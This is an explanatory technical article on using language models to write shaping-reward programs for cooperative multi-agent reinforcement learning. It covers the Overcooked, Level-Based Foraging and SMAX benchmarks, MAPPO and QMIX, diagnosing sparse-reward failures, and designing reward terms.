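# Reward programs written by language models for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

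## Background on cooperative tasks, rare rewards and reward programs

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents, by trial and error, to do a job together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced one example, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They call one of its kitchens Forced Coordination because neither cook can serve a soup alone. One cook can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving hatch, so every onion and dish has to be passed across the counter between them. Three onions go into a pot, and the soup cooks for 20 time steps. The second cook then puts it on a dish and carries it to the hatch. The team earns 20 points when the soup is delivered and none for the earlier steps.

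Each cook has six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on the tile in front of the cook. Delivering a first soup takes at least eight interactions from one cook and nine from the other, in a workable order and with the right steps in between. Cooks that act at random hardly ever deliver a soup, and without a delivery they have no reward to learn from. One remedy is to give the agents small extra rewards for progress during training. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write the code that computes these rewards.

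### The learning problem

The state of the game at each time step includes where the cooks stand, what they hold and how many onions are in each pot. Every agent chooses an action, the rules of the game determine the next state, and the environment gives a reward. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. In practice, it is a neural network that turns the agent's observation into a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it.

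Learning algorithms usually use a discounted return, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) uses $\gamma = 0.99$ for Overcooked. At that value, a 20-point delivery 100 steps away is worth about 7.3 points now, and one 200 steps away is worth about 2.7.

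In a shared-reward cooperative game every agent receives the same task reward, and the team looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r^{\text{task}}_0+\gamma\,r^{\text{task}}_1+\gamma^2\,r^{\text{task}}_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\,r^{\text{task}}_{T-1}\,\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes that the team plays with $\pi$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $r^{\text{task}}_t$ is the task reward at step $t$. Scores usually omit the discount. Urgun and Gungor include $\gamma$ in the objective, but one of their baselines delivers 7.40 soups per episode and has a reported return of 148, which is exactly 20 points per soup with no discount. The task return means the undiscounted sum of task rewards, excluding any added rewards.

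In many tasks, each agent also sees only part of the state. A soldier in a simulated battle, for example, sees only what is nearby and must act on that and what it remembers. Researchers call a cooperative game with this restriction a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

A single controller can choose actions for all the agents, but the number of joint actions grows quickly. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions, which is manageable, but ten soldiers with sixteen actions each have more than a trillion. Each agent can instead learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This avoids the large joint action space, but the environment keeps changing as the teammates learn. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent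 learning is not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration.

Most current work takes a middle course called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training happens in a simulator, so the learning algorithm can use the full state and all agents' observations. After training, each agent's policy acts only on that agent's own observations and history.

### MAPPO and QMIX

MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, trains two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the return still to come, and because only training needs it, it can take global information as input. Agents play a batch of episodes with the current actor, and the learner compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. The difference is the advantage $A$, positive when things went better than expected. Writing $w$ for the ratio of an action's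 new probability to its old one, the actor then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The clipping removes any gain from pushing a probability more than a fraction $\epsilon$ beyond its old value in the favoured direction. That restraint probably matters more in a team than for a single agent, since every change in one policy alters the problem the others face. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, advise keeping $\epsilon$ under 0.2 and making at most ten passes over each batch on hard tasks. Agents of the same kind normally share one actor and one critic.

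QMIX learns values instead of probabilities. Each agent has a network that gives a score $Q_a$ to each of its possible actions, and a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into a single estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the team's return. Rashid and colleagues allow the mixing network only non-negative weights, which guarantees that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a}\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every agent } a.$$

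A higher score for one agent can then never lower the estimate for the team, so the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action and can be found without searching through the combinations. During training, the learner draws past episodes from a replay buffer and moves $Q_{tot}$ towards $r+\gamma\max Q_{tot}'$, the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next step. The mixing weights depend on the global state, and the mixing network is discarded after training.

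The constraint limits which games QMIX can represent. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. B is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and QMIX can represent the values. If the payoff for two As is 2 instead of 0, A becomes the better reply to a partner who plays A. QMIX can't correctly represent this game or any other in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do in the same step. Handoffs and joint lifts can easily have this structure.

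The $r$ in the QMIX target is a single reward for the whole team. An actor-critic learner such as MAPPO can compute advantages for each agent separately, so a reward program can give teammates different rewards without any change to the learner's structure.

MAPPO does better than QMIX in the published comparisons, though often only slightly. Yu and colleagues tested both on battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) benchmark. The two had similar results on most maps, but on one where six units face eight, MAPPO had a median win rate of 88.3% and QMIX 9.4%. MAPPO discards its episodes after each update while QMIX reuses them, so Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, gave learners of MAPPO's type ten times as many time steps as learners of QMIX's type.

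Training for more steps does not always take longer. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) timed single training runs in *JaxMARL*, a library that runs environments and learners together on a graphics processor. In Overcooked, runs took 1 minute with PPO methods and 10 minutes with Q-learning methods. In simulated combat, they took 10 minutes and 60 minutes, respectively. This difference matters to anyone who must train a new team for each reward program they test.

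### Three benchmarks

**Overcooked** has five standard kitchens. Cramped Room puts both cooks in a tight space where they collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver. Coordination Ring makes the cooks circulate between opposite corners, so they need to agree on a direction. Forced Coordination is the divided kitchen already described. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it, but this solution is not obvious. Each cook observes the whole kitchen in the JaxMARL version, so the difficulty comes from coordination rather than missing information.

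The task reward is 20 points per delivery. The benchmark also has native shaping, a hand-written set of extra rewards. As *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lists them, these are 5 points for collecting a finished soup, and 3 points each time a cook adds an ingredient to a pot or takes a dish that the team needs. They go to the cook who performs the step, not to the team. They total 17 points per soup, nearly as much as the delivery reward.

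In Forced Coordination, the two cooks receive very unequal shares of the reward. The cook beside the pots collects at least 14 of the 17 points. The cook who supplies every ingredient gets at most the 3 points for the dish, and nothing for putting an onion within the other cook's reach, although no soup can be made without that step.

Native shaping also varies between studies. Carroll and colleagues reduced it steadily to zero over training, and JaxMARL's reference configuration reduces it too, whereas Urgun held it constant to match the schedule of the generated rewards. Reported gains "over native shaping" can therefore be measured against different baselines.

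In **Level-Based Foraging**, agents move around a grid with scattered food, and the only act they must coordinate is loading it. Every agent and food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if the levels of those loading it at the same time sum to at least the item's level. For example, two agents of levels 1 and 2 must both stand next to a level-3 item and load it together. Papoudakis and colleagues, who released the environment publicly, include variants in which every collection needs the entire team. Rewards scale with the level of the food. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version in which they sum to 1 over a fully solved episode.

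*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harder configuration, in which each agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it and the food levels are set so that no agent can collect food alone. The smaller map is an eight-by-eight grid with two agents and two food items, and the larger is an eleven-by-eleven grid with six agents and four items. A failed attempt to load food earns no reward, however close it came to succeeding.

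**SMAX** is a team combat environment. Rutherford and colleagues wrote it as a fast approximation of SMAC that does not need the StarCraft II game engine. Each learning agent controls one unit, observes the health, position, type and last action of the units within its sight range, and can move in four directions, stop, or shoot at a particular enemy. Built-in rules control the enemy units. Some scenarios are named after their line-ups, such as 10m_vs_11m, in which ten marines face eleven. Others draw unit types and starting positions at random for each episode, so a team cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves.

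The default SMAX reward gives half of the possible return for reducing enemy health and half for winning. Urgun separates the two by giving a task reward of 1 for eliminating every enemy with at least one ally still alive and counting the rewards for damage as native shaping. The average task return therefore equals the win rate. This separation is useful because a mixed score can give a team that never wins about half of the possible points. In the older benchmark, the reward for damage grew with the number of agents, and in a battle of 27 marines against 30, a random policy collected about 10 of a possible 20 points, almost all for damage and kills.

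### Shaping rewards and reward programs

A shaping reward is an extra reward that agents receive during training for intermediate progress and that evaluation ignores. Native shaping is one example. A reward program is a piece of executable code that does the same job: it reads what happened in a time step and returns one number per agent. Agent $i$ then trains on

$$r^{\,i,\text{train}}_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \lambda\,\rho^{\,i}_t,$$

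where $\rho^{\,i}_t$ is the program's payment to that agent and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. In the divided kitchen a program might pay the first cook for setting down an onion while a pot has room, and the second for moving that onion into the pot.

In Urgun's definition, the program takes the state before the step, the joint action, the state after it, the task reward and a small memory that resets when an episode ends. The memory lets it detect, for instance, that it has already given a reward for an onion. The program runs only in training and the finished policies do not need it, so it can read parts of the state that the agents never observe.

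The weight $\lambda$ keeps the program's rewards in proportion to the task reward. Urgun sets $\lambda$ to 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.01 in SMAX, so a program in Overcooked has to return 30 to add 3 points to a cook's training reward. In those experiments, the generated program replaces the native shaping. The training reward always includes the task reward, but agents may still neglect the goal if they find the program's rewards easier to earn than the reward for a delivery. Potential-based shaping is one form of shaping that has been proven to leave the best policies unchanged under certain conditions.

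### From hand-written shaping to generated code

For most of the field's history, people wrote shaping rewards by hand and adjusted them until training worked. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their resulting rewards were sub-optimal. Language models that could write working code offered an alternative to this manual process. An early system, L2R, used a language model to fill in a template describing a robot's motion and then set the parameters of reward functions that people had already written.

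Two systems published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, dropped that restriction and let the model write free-form reward code for single robots. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a goal in plain language, such as pushing a chair to a marked position, and a compact Python description of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated code performed about as well as, or better than, policies trained on rewards written by human experts. When a policy went wrong, a person could comment on a video of it, and the model rewrote the reward.

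Eureka replaced the human viewer with an automatic search that trains a policy on each proposed program and feeds a summary of the training back to the model. Ma and colleagues ran it on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot, and report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Their breakdown shows Eureka matching or beating the human rewards on all 9 tasks in one suite and 15 of the 20 in another, so the 83% (24 of 29) includes ties. The learner's settings suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but each search could try up to 80 programs and score them on the true task measure, against a single human reward per task. The result was strong evidence that a language model could write usable reward code.

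The earlier work did not cover teams. A program for one robot returns one number, but a program for a team must specify which agents to reward, and a reward that helps one agent learn can draw it away from what its partner needs. Work on teams followed in 2025 and 2026. Urgun's survey of this work includes LAMARL (2025), which generated rewards and starting policies for groups of cooperating robots, a 2025 method that used language models to divide credit for a team's result, and PCRD (2026), which designed rewards for vehicles driving in a platoon. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that hand-made rewards are becoming obsolete, but as late as January 2026 it still described direct demonstrations with several agents as limited.

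Urgun and Gungor's study followed in March 2026. It searches for a separate reward program for each of four Overcooked kitchens and judges every candidate by task return alone. GARDEN set a harder test in October. A single program has to work for a whole family of kitchens or battles, and it is then used to train new teams in scenarios that the language model had no access to while writing it.

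## Finding out where and why the team is stuck

A learning curve can stay at zero because the team has never stumbled on success or because it has learned to avoid the step that leads to it, and the curve doesn't show which. A curve that rises and then levels off doesn't show whether an agent is idle or a piece of equipment is unused. These problems need different rewards, and some need no reward program at all, so it is worth training one team on the task reward alone and studying what its agents do. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026), a system in which language models adjust a shaping reward during training, starts every search with a diagnostic run of this kind.

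### The reward is never reached

Suppose that success needs six events in sequence, and that untrained agents manage each one with probability 0.2 once the previous one has happened. The chance that an episode contains all six is

$$0.2^6 = 0.000064 = \frac{1}{15{,}625}.$$

Urgun trained each Overcooked team for about five million steps, or roughly 12,500 episodes of 400 steps. Over that many episodes, a team that kept playing at random would average 0.8 successes and have a 45% chance of never succeeding. Rewarding the first event gives the agents something to learn from in one episode in five. Once they manage that event almost every time, the second event also happens in about one episode in five, so they can learn from a reward for that too. Real agents can retry within an episode and their events are rarely independent, so the probabilities for an actual task have to come from its logs.

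With no successes, the learner has nothing to work on. Near the old policy, MAPPO's objective has the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t\mid o_t)\Big],$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $A_t$ is the advantage of the action $a_t$ it took. If every return in the batch is zero, the true advantage of every action is zero, and so is the sum. The critic does start out with small random errors, so the first updates are not exactly zero, but they follow those errors and carry no information about the task. They fade as the critic learns to predict zero. Any bonus for varied choices remains, and it pushes the policy back towards random play. QMIX fares no better: without rewards, its target is only its own discounted estimate, and its scores for different actions drift towards the same value.

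The share of a task's transitions that give a reward is a poor measure of its difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, built a small environment with 101 possible transitions, three of which reached the goal and gave a reward. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions, which raised the rewarded share from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97, but agents exploring at random for 200,000 steps reached the goal less often.

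The position of the rewards matters more. Molinghen and Lenaerts treat a task as a graph of states and transitions, and define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut every route from start to goal. If no transition in that set gives more reward than an ordinary step, they say the bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics. The counter in Forced Coordination is an example under the task reward, because every soup depends on handoffs that earn no reward.

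Molinghen and Lenaerts ran their main test in a grid world with four agents and three lasers. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but dies in a beam of any other colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns a reward of 1, and crossing a laser earns nothing. They trained teams with QMIX, VDN (which adds up the agents' individual scores), QPLEX (a third factorisation method), and MASER and HAVEN, two methods designed to find subgoals for themselves. None of the five solved the map. When they removed the zero-incentive dynamics, MASER and HAVEN completed the task. They attribute this to both methods needing some reward at a subgoal before they can recognise it. MASER, for instance, picks out subgoals by their expected return.

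On a second map with two lasers, VDN learned a good policy significantly faster when the team received a reward the first time each agent crossed each beam in an episode. Delaying these rewards by one to four steps, without changing their number, led to worse policies as the delay grew. A reward program should therefore give the reward at the step where the team passes the bottleneck, which requires knowing where the bottleneck is. The simplest way to find it is to list the events the task needs and count how often each one follows the one before.

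### Agents learn to avoid the joint action

Suppose two robots can lift a crate only together. A joint lift pays each of them 10, a robot that lifts alone loses 2, and waiting pays nothing. If the partner lifts with probability $p$, the expected payoff from lifting is

$$10p - 2(1-p) = 12p - 2,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 1/6. (If both robots bear the cost of a lone lift, waiting is no longer free and the threshold becomes 1/7.)

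Whether a new team starts above the threshold depends on how many actions the robots can choose from. If they can only lift or wait, a random partner lifts half the time, and the robots learn to lift more often. With ten actions, a random partner lifts one time in ten, and an attempt to lift loses 0.8 on average. Each robot then lifts less often, which makes lifting even less worthwhile for the other. Both end up waiting, although lifting together is still the best choice.

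Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to a 2006 paper by Panait and colleagues, but the term is older. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, defined it for algorithms that evolve separate populations of partial solutions and score each solution by how well it works with members of the other populations. Such populations move towards strategies that do fairly well with many partners, even when a strategy that needs one particular partner would do better. Wiegand showed with a mathematical model that this can happen even with infinite populations and no noise, so collecting more data does not solve the problem.

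By 2006, Panait and colleagues had an algorithm for the same problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, revise it heavily and give an example in which nobody loses anything by failing to coordinate. Both agents receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
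| **Agent plays a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Agent plays c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

With a partner that acts at random, action a gives an average reward of 3.3, b gives 3.7 and c gives 4.3, so the agents drift towards playing c together, which gives 7, and miss the reward of 10. Removing penalties from a reward is therefore not always enough.

Wei and Luke say that the problem needs at least three actions per agent, and the crate example shows why. If the robots share a penalty $c$ for a lone lift, the threshold is $c/(10+2c)$, which is below one half however large $c$ is. Two robots that choose at random between lifting and waiting each lift half the time, so they always start above the threshold. With a third action, they can start below it. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a three-action game with a reward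 of 3 for a joint success and −6 for a lone attempt. If the penalty is shared, the threshold is 2/5, but a partner choosing at random makes the attempt only 1/3 of the time.

Switching learners may not help. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) found that value-based and policy-gradient learners could both fail in this way. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically how this failure hinders policy-gradient methods in games with continuous actions.

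A reward for reaching the crate would help little here, because the robots already reach it but then don't lift. The reward has to make trying to lift worthwhile. An extra point for lifting while the partner is in position lowers the threshold from 1/6 to 1/12. Robots with ten actions start out lifting with probability 1/10, which is just above the new threshold.

### One agent does all the work

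Under a shared reward, an agent can receive the full reward without doing anything. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid world in which a locked door opens only after agents trigger both of its switches. Every agent receives 1 point whenever anyone triggers a switch. If the orange agent learns to do this before the green agent does, it can trigger both switches while the green agent stands idle and still receives 2 points. The team still gets through the door, but later than if each agent had gone to a different switch.

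The idle agent's position tends to get worse with time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), crediting earlier work by Sunehag and colleagues, explains that once one agent has a useful policy, a second agent that explores is likely to get in its way. This lowers the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stop exploring.

Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Lazy Agents*, argue that lazy agents are a large part of what makes sparse team rewards hard, and show experimentally that they harm both exploration and the use of what the team has already learned. They define a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on the parts of the environment outside the agents. To estimate that effect, they train a model of how those parts change and use it to predict what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Two extra rewards then encourage agents to have an effect, individually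 and together. Their method achieved state-of-the-art results at the time on tasks including sparse-reward versions of SMAC and a football simulator. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same behaviour in teams of language models, where one model came to dominate a pair trained together by reinforcement learning.

An agent that does less than its teammates is not always lazy. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook should fill the pots while the other delivers, and in some tasks one agent's job is mostly to keep out of the way. Replaying evaluation episodes with one agent held still tests its contribution directly. If the task return does not fall, that agent was contributing nothing. The motionless agent should be parked somewhere harmless, since in a narrow kitchen it may block a corridor. The usual remedy for a lazy agent is to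 reward each agent separately for its own contribution, and there are several ways to divide the credit.

### The team succeeds but leaves capacity unused

Problems are hardest to notice in a team that already does well. While developing GARDEN's reward program for Overcooked, the language model wrote its own analysis of recorded movements by teams trained with native shaping. In a kitchen called Bottleneck, which has two pots, it found that the second pot stayed empty throughout eight episodes of 400 steps. The team averaged nine deliveries per episode. At 20 steps per soup, nine soups take only 180 steps of cooking, so cooking time did not limit the team. A second pot still helps because cooks can fill it while the first is busy.

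The revised reward program took account of which ingredients the pots still needed, measured distances along routes that go around walls, and shared part of the credit for production between the cooks. Teams trained on it used both pots, and deliveries in the recorded episodes rose from nine to twelve. In a separate evaluation over 64 episodes, the mean task return was 33.5% higher. Urgun does not claim to know which of the three changes was responsible. The comparison used only one training seed, and the program was a draft, not the one GARDEN finally selected. The diagnosis is still solid, and it could not have been made from curves of returns or losses.

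### Telling the problems apart in the logs

Most of the necessary measurements are counts of events, broken down by agent and by stage of training.

| Problem | Task return | Pattern in the event counts | Measurement that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward never reached | Zero from the start | Counts collapse after one particular event | How often each event follows the one before |
| Joint action avoided | Zero or low | Agents reach the right place, but attempts become rarer as training goes on | How often a partner joins an attempt, compared with the break-even probability |
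| One agent idle | Above zero, often with slow episodes | One agent accounts for nearly all useful events | Task return with the other agent held still |
| Capacity unused | Good, then level | Every necessary event occurs, but a pot, route or unit sees no use | Use of each resource per episode |

The cases in the first two rows are easy to confuse because both can produce a return of zero. They differ in how often the agents try the joint action as training goes on. Agents that have never found the reward keep trying the action at about the rate of random play, whereas agents that have learned to avoid the action start at that rate and then try it less often. A log that covers only the end of training won't show this decline.

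In Level-Based Foraging, Wu and colleagues log how much of the map the agents cover, how they move near food, how often they fail to collect it, whether they crowd around the same item, and how unevenly they spread over the available targets. High coverage with many failed attempts suggests that agents find the food but do not arrive together, a problem that a reward for exploring would not solve.

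Urgun and Gungor use two more general measures. Payoff imbalance compares the total shaping rewards $S_1$ and $S_2$ that two agents collect:

$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1-S_2|}{|S_1|+|S_2|}.$$

The imbalance is 0 when the agents earn the same and 1 when one of them earns everything. However, it measures reward and may reflect little of the work each agent does. In Forced Coordination, the native shaping gives one cook at least 14 points and the other at most 3, an imbalance of about 0.65 or more (ignoring the discount), even though the cook with fewer points handles every ingredient. Putting counts of useful events into the same formula is a better way to look for an idle agent.

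Action coupling is the mutual information between two agents' actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, knowing one agent's action barely helps you predict the other's. A higher value can indicate coordination, but two cooks who keep sidestepping into each other's way in a corridor will also score above 0. The measure is undefined for an agent that always stands still, because its actions do not vary.

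### When another remedy is better

A reward program helps a team little if the team already succeeds without one. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, MAPPO with the task reward alone reached the maximum return of 1.00 on four of five foraging maps. On the smallest of these, their adaptive shaping raised the average return over training only from 0.89 to 0.92. On the fifth map, a 15-by-15 grid with three agents and four food items, the best return rose from 0.75 to 0.98.

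With QMIX on that same large map, the best return rose only from 0.05 to 0.10. The learner may have been at fault, or it may only have needed more training, since Wu and colleagues gave QMIX about two million steps there and MAPPO ten million. QMIX also cannot represent some coordination problems, and where that is the obstacle, the learner is the first thing to change. A reward program cannot supply information that an agent lacks when it acts. If a soldier must respond to an ally beyond its sight range, the policy needs memory or communication.

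**Intrinsic rewards for exploration** have an advantage when a shaping signal would help but nobody can list the intermediate steps. They reward agents for reaching unfamiliar states, for example by counting visits or by measuring how badly a network predicts what the agents see. Other versions reward agents for influencing one another. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) tests this idea on a task where a box moves only when two agents push it in the same direction at the same time, and the agents are rewarded only if it reaches the wall within 300 steps. Exploration bonuses are limited because most unfamiliar states don't help with the task. Molinghen and Lenaerts point out that these bonuses also don't guarantee that the best policy for the task stays the best.

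**Curricula** start with an easier version of the task and make it harder as the team improves. They suit tasks whose difficulty is easy to adjust. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) uses a task that gives 4 points when agents occupy all the landmarks at once. Agents are less likely to do this by chance in a larger area, so a small area is a natural place to start. *CCL* (2025) evolves the training tasks alongside the agents.

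CURO, a curriculum method by Shi and colleagues, targets relative overgeneralisation. It changes the task's reward to create easier source tasks, then transfers the learned values and stored episodes to the real task. With the crate, this could mean removing the penalty for a lone lift until both robots lift regularly, then restoring it. The method overcame severe cases with QMIX and two policy-gradient learners. A reward program could cancel the same penalty, but a curriculum ends with training on the original reward. CURO requires someone who can alter the task and choose a sequence of source tasks that leads to the real one.

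Lenient learning, which Wei and Luke refine, addresses the same problem by changing how agents learn from failure. At first, each agent judges an action mainly by the best result it has produced, so a partner's early mistakes count little against it. Later, the agent shifts towards the average result, because in a game with random rewards the best result may have been luck.

**Value factorisation**, the approach of VDN and QMIX, helps to work out which agent deserves credit, but it needs some reward to divide. Urgun and Gungor note that such methods depend on a sufficiently dense signal. Sparse rewards may slow these methods without preventing them from learning. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, QMIX and VDN made little progress in the training time that was enough for rewards based on a language model's judgements, but they learned much faster after a few hundred thousand steps. Factorisation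 can also introduce errors. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several designs on a game that gives a high reward only if every agent picks the same action. Most of the factorised designs ranked the safer actions correctly, but only one ranked the coordinated action correctly, and another gave it a large negative value.

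These remedies can work together. Molinghen and Lenaerts, for example, gave their laser rewards to a team trained with VDN. Which remedy works best on its own is less clear, because neither Urgun, Wu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues compare their language-model rewards with a curriculum or an exploration bonus.

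## Writing the reward program

If the logs show that onions never cross the counter, the next step is to write code that detects when one does and rewards the cook responsible. People still choose what the language model reads and specify the form of its answer. The model writes the reward function, which must pass a few automatic checks before it is used for training.

### What the model is shown

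Most prompts contain a task description, some of the environment's source code, a list of the signals the environment logs, and the required function signature. *LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) prints its prompt in full. The prompt begins with a request for two Python functions, one that rewards each agent for its own part and one that rewards the whole team, and an example of the expected signature. The task description follows, along with the code that builds the agents' observations and an instruction to use only variables that exist in the environment. In later rounds, the prompt also contains the training results and a request for better functions.

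Urgun and Gungor give the model a task description, a schema of the logged signals, the interface and summaries of earlier candidates. Newer systems let the model look up information itself. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) put the environment code in a read-only folder, where the model can open any file. On a set of two-handed manipulation tasks, the model read about 177,000 tokens (fragments of words) per candidate, compared with about 3,900 for Eureka.

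The model in GARDEN can also read the source code of the native shaping. Urgun does not allow the generated program to import or call that code, but the model can borrow ideas from it. A gain over native shaping therefore doesn't show that the model could have designed the reward from a description of the task alone.

*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how the contents of the prompt affect a language model's success at writing reward functions and starting policies. In its task, robots must spread out evenly inside a target shape without colliding. The full prompt included ready-made helper functions and a series of questions leading from the task's constraints to the sub-goals that the reward should check. With the full prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a correct reward function and starting policy in 68.5% of 200 trials. The success rate fell to 40% without the questions,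 2.5% without the helper functions and 1% without either.

Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its logic matched a reference solution, so a useful reward with different logic would have counted as a failure. Current models are also much stronger than o1-preview and probably need the questions less. Even so, the drop without helper functions is large enough to suggest they are worth writing. For a kitchen, useful helper functions would compute the walking distance between two tiles and check whether a cook can reach a given counter.

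### What goes in and what comes out

Urgun and Gungor place a fixed feature map $\phi$ between the environment and the program. After each step, it turns the old state, the joint action, the new state and the logged signals into a set of features:

$$x_t=\phi(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t,s_{t+1},\text{info}_t).$$

The program $p$ receives these features and the task reward, and returns one number for each of the $n$ agents:

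$$\rho_t=p(x_t,\,r^{\text{task}}_t)\in\mathbb{R}^n.$$

Ordinary reward code for multi-agent games has much the same form. The *Rewards* page in the documentation for cogrid, a library of grid games, describes a function that takes the previous state, the new state and the actions, and returns an array with one reward per agent.

A program written for this interface cannot reward anything the feature map leaves out. For example, if the features record what each cook is holding but not which tile it faces, the program may not be able to tell whether an onion went onto the counter or into a pot. However, a short list of clearly named features gives the model less to misread.

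GARDEN gives the program the states themselves, along with the small memory $h_t$ that resets every episode. The program returns an updated memory together with the agents' rewards:

$$R:\ (h_t,\ r^{\text{task}}_t,\ s_t,\ s_{t+1},\ \mathbf{a}_t)\ \longmapsto\ (h_{t+1},\ \rho_t).$$

Besides preventing repeated rewards for the same event, the memory lets a program wait to reward a step until a later event shows that the step was useful. But the agents don't observe the memory, so two situations that look identical to them can bring different rewards, which makes the return harder for the critic to predict.

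A GARDEN program has to work in several kitchens, and Urgun does not specify which one it is running in. Rewards tied to particular coordinates would be useless in a new layout. The program could still be able to identify the layout from the wall positions, so Urgun tests generalisation by experiment instead of assuming it.

### Kinds of reward term

An event bonus rewards one specific event, such as a cook putting an onion on the counter. It is the most precise kind of term and can reward the exact step that gets the team through an interaction bottleneck. However, it gives no guidance until the event first occurs, so either untrained agents must sometimes cause the event by accident, or the program needs a bonus for an earlier event or a term that leads them towards it.

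A distance term rewards agents for being closer to a target, so it can guide them before they reach it. Wei and colleagues give a program made almost entirely of such terms. Each of two agents knows which landmark its partner should go to and has to communicate this. The program subtracts the partner's distance to its landmark from the reward and adds 10 points if that distance is below 0.1. A later version doubles the distance penalty and has three bonus levels: 15 points within 0.1, 8 within 0.2 and 4 within 0.3. The reward for a partner 0.25 away is now $-0.5+4=3.5$ points, so the program clearly rewards getting close as well as arriving.

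The program gives these rewards at every step, which suits a task where agents should stay at their landmarks. In a kitchen, the same design would reward a cook for standing next to the pot and doing nothing. Distance terms bring agents to a bottleneck but don't get them through it, and they can also lead agents to the wrong place. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) describes code that always sent a cook to the nearest serving station. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook's nearest station was on the other side of the kitchen, which the cook couldn't get to, so every delivery failed even though the cook could reach another station. Measuring distance along walkable routes, as GARDEN's draft for the Bottleneck kitchen did, avoids this mistake.

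A readiness term rewards agents when the conditions for a joint action are in place, whether or not they go on to act. In Level-Based Foraging, agents are ready when those with a high enough combined level are standing next to the same food. In the divided kitchen, the second cook could count as ready when facing the counter with empty hands while an onion is on it. Readiness terms are useful at a bottleneck because waiting for a partner otherwise earns nothing. But they can discourage the joint action if agents earn more by staying ready than by acting. Rewarding agents only when they become ready, instead of at every step they remain so, reduces that risk.

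Penalties discourage behaviour such as blocking a corridor or standing idle. They are hard to write because a cook who stands still may be wasting time or may be waiting for a partner to bring an onion. When two cooks meet head-on in a corridor, it is also hard to decide which one to penalise. Penalising both may teach them to avoid the corridor even when it is the only route to the pot.

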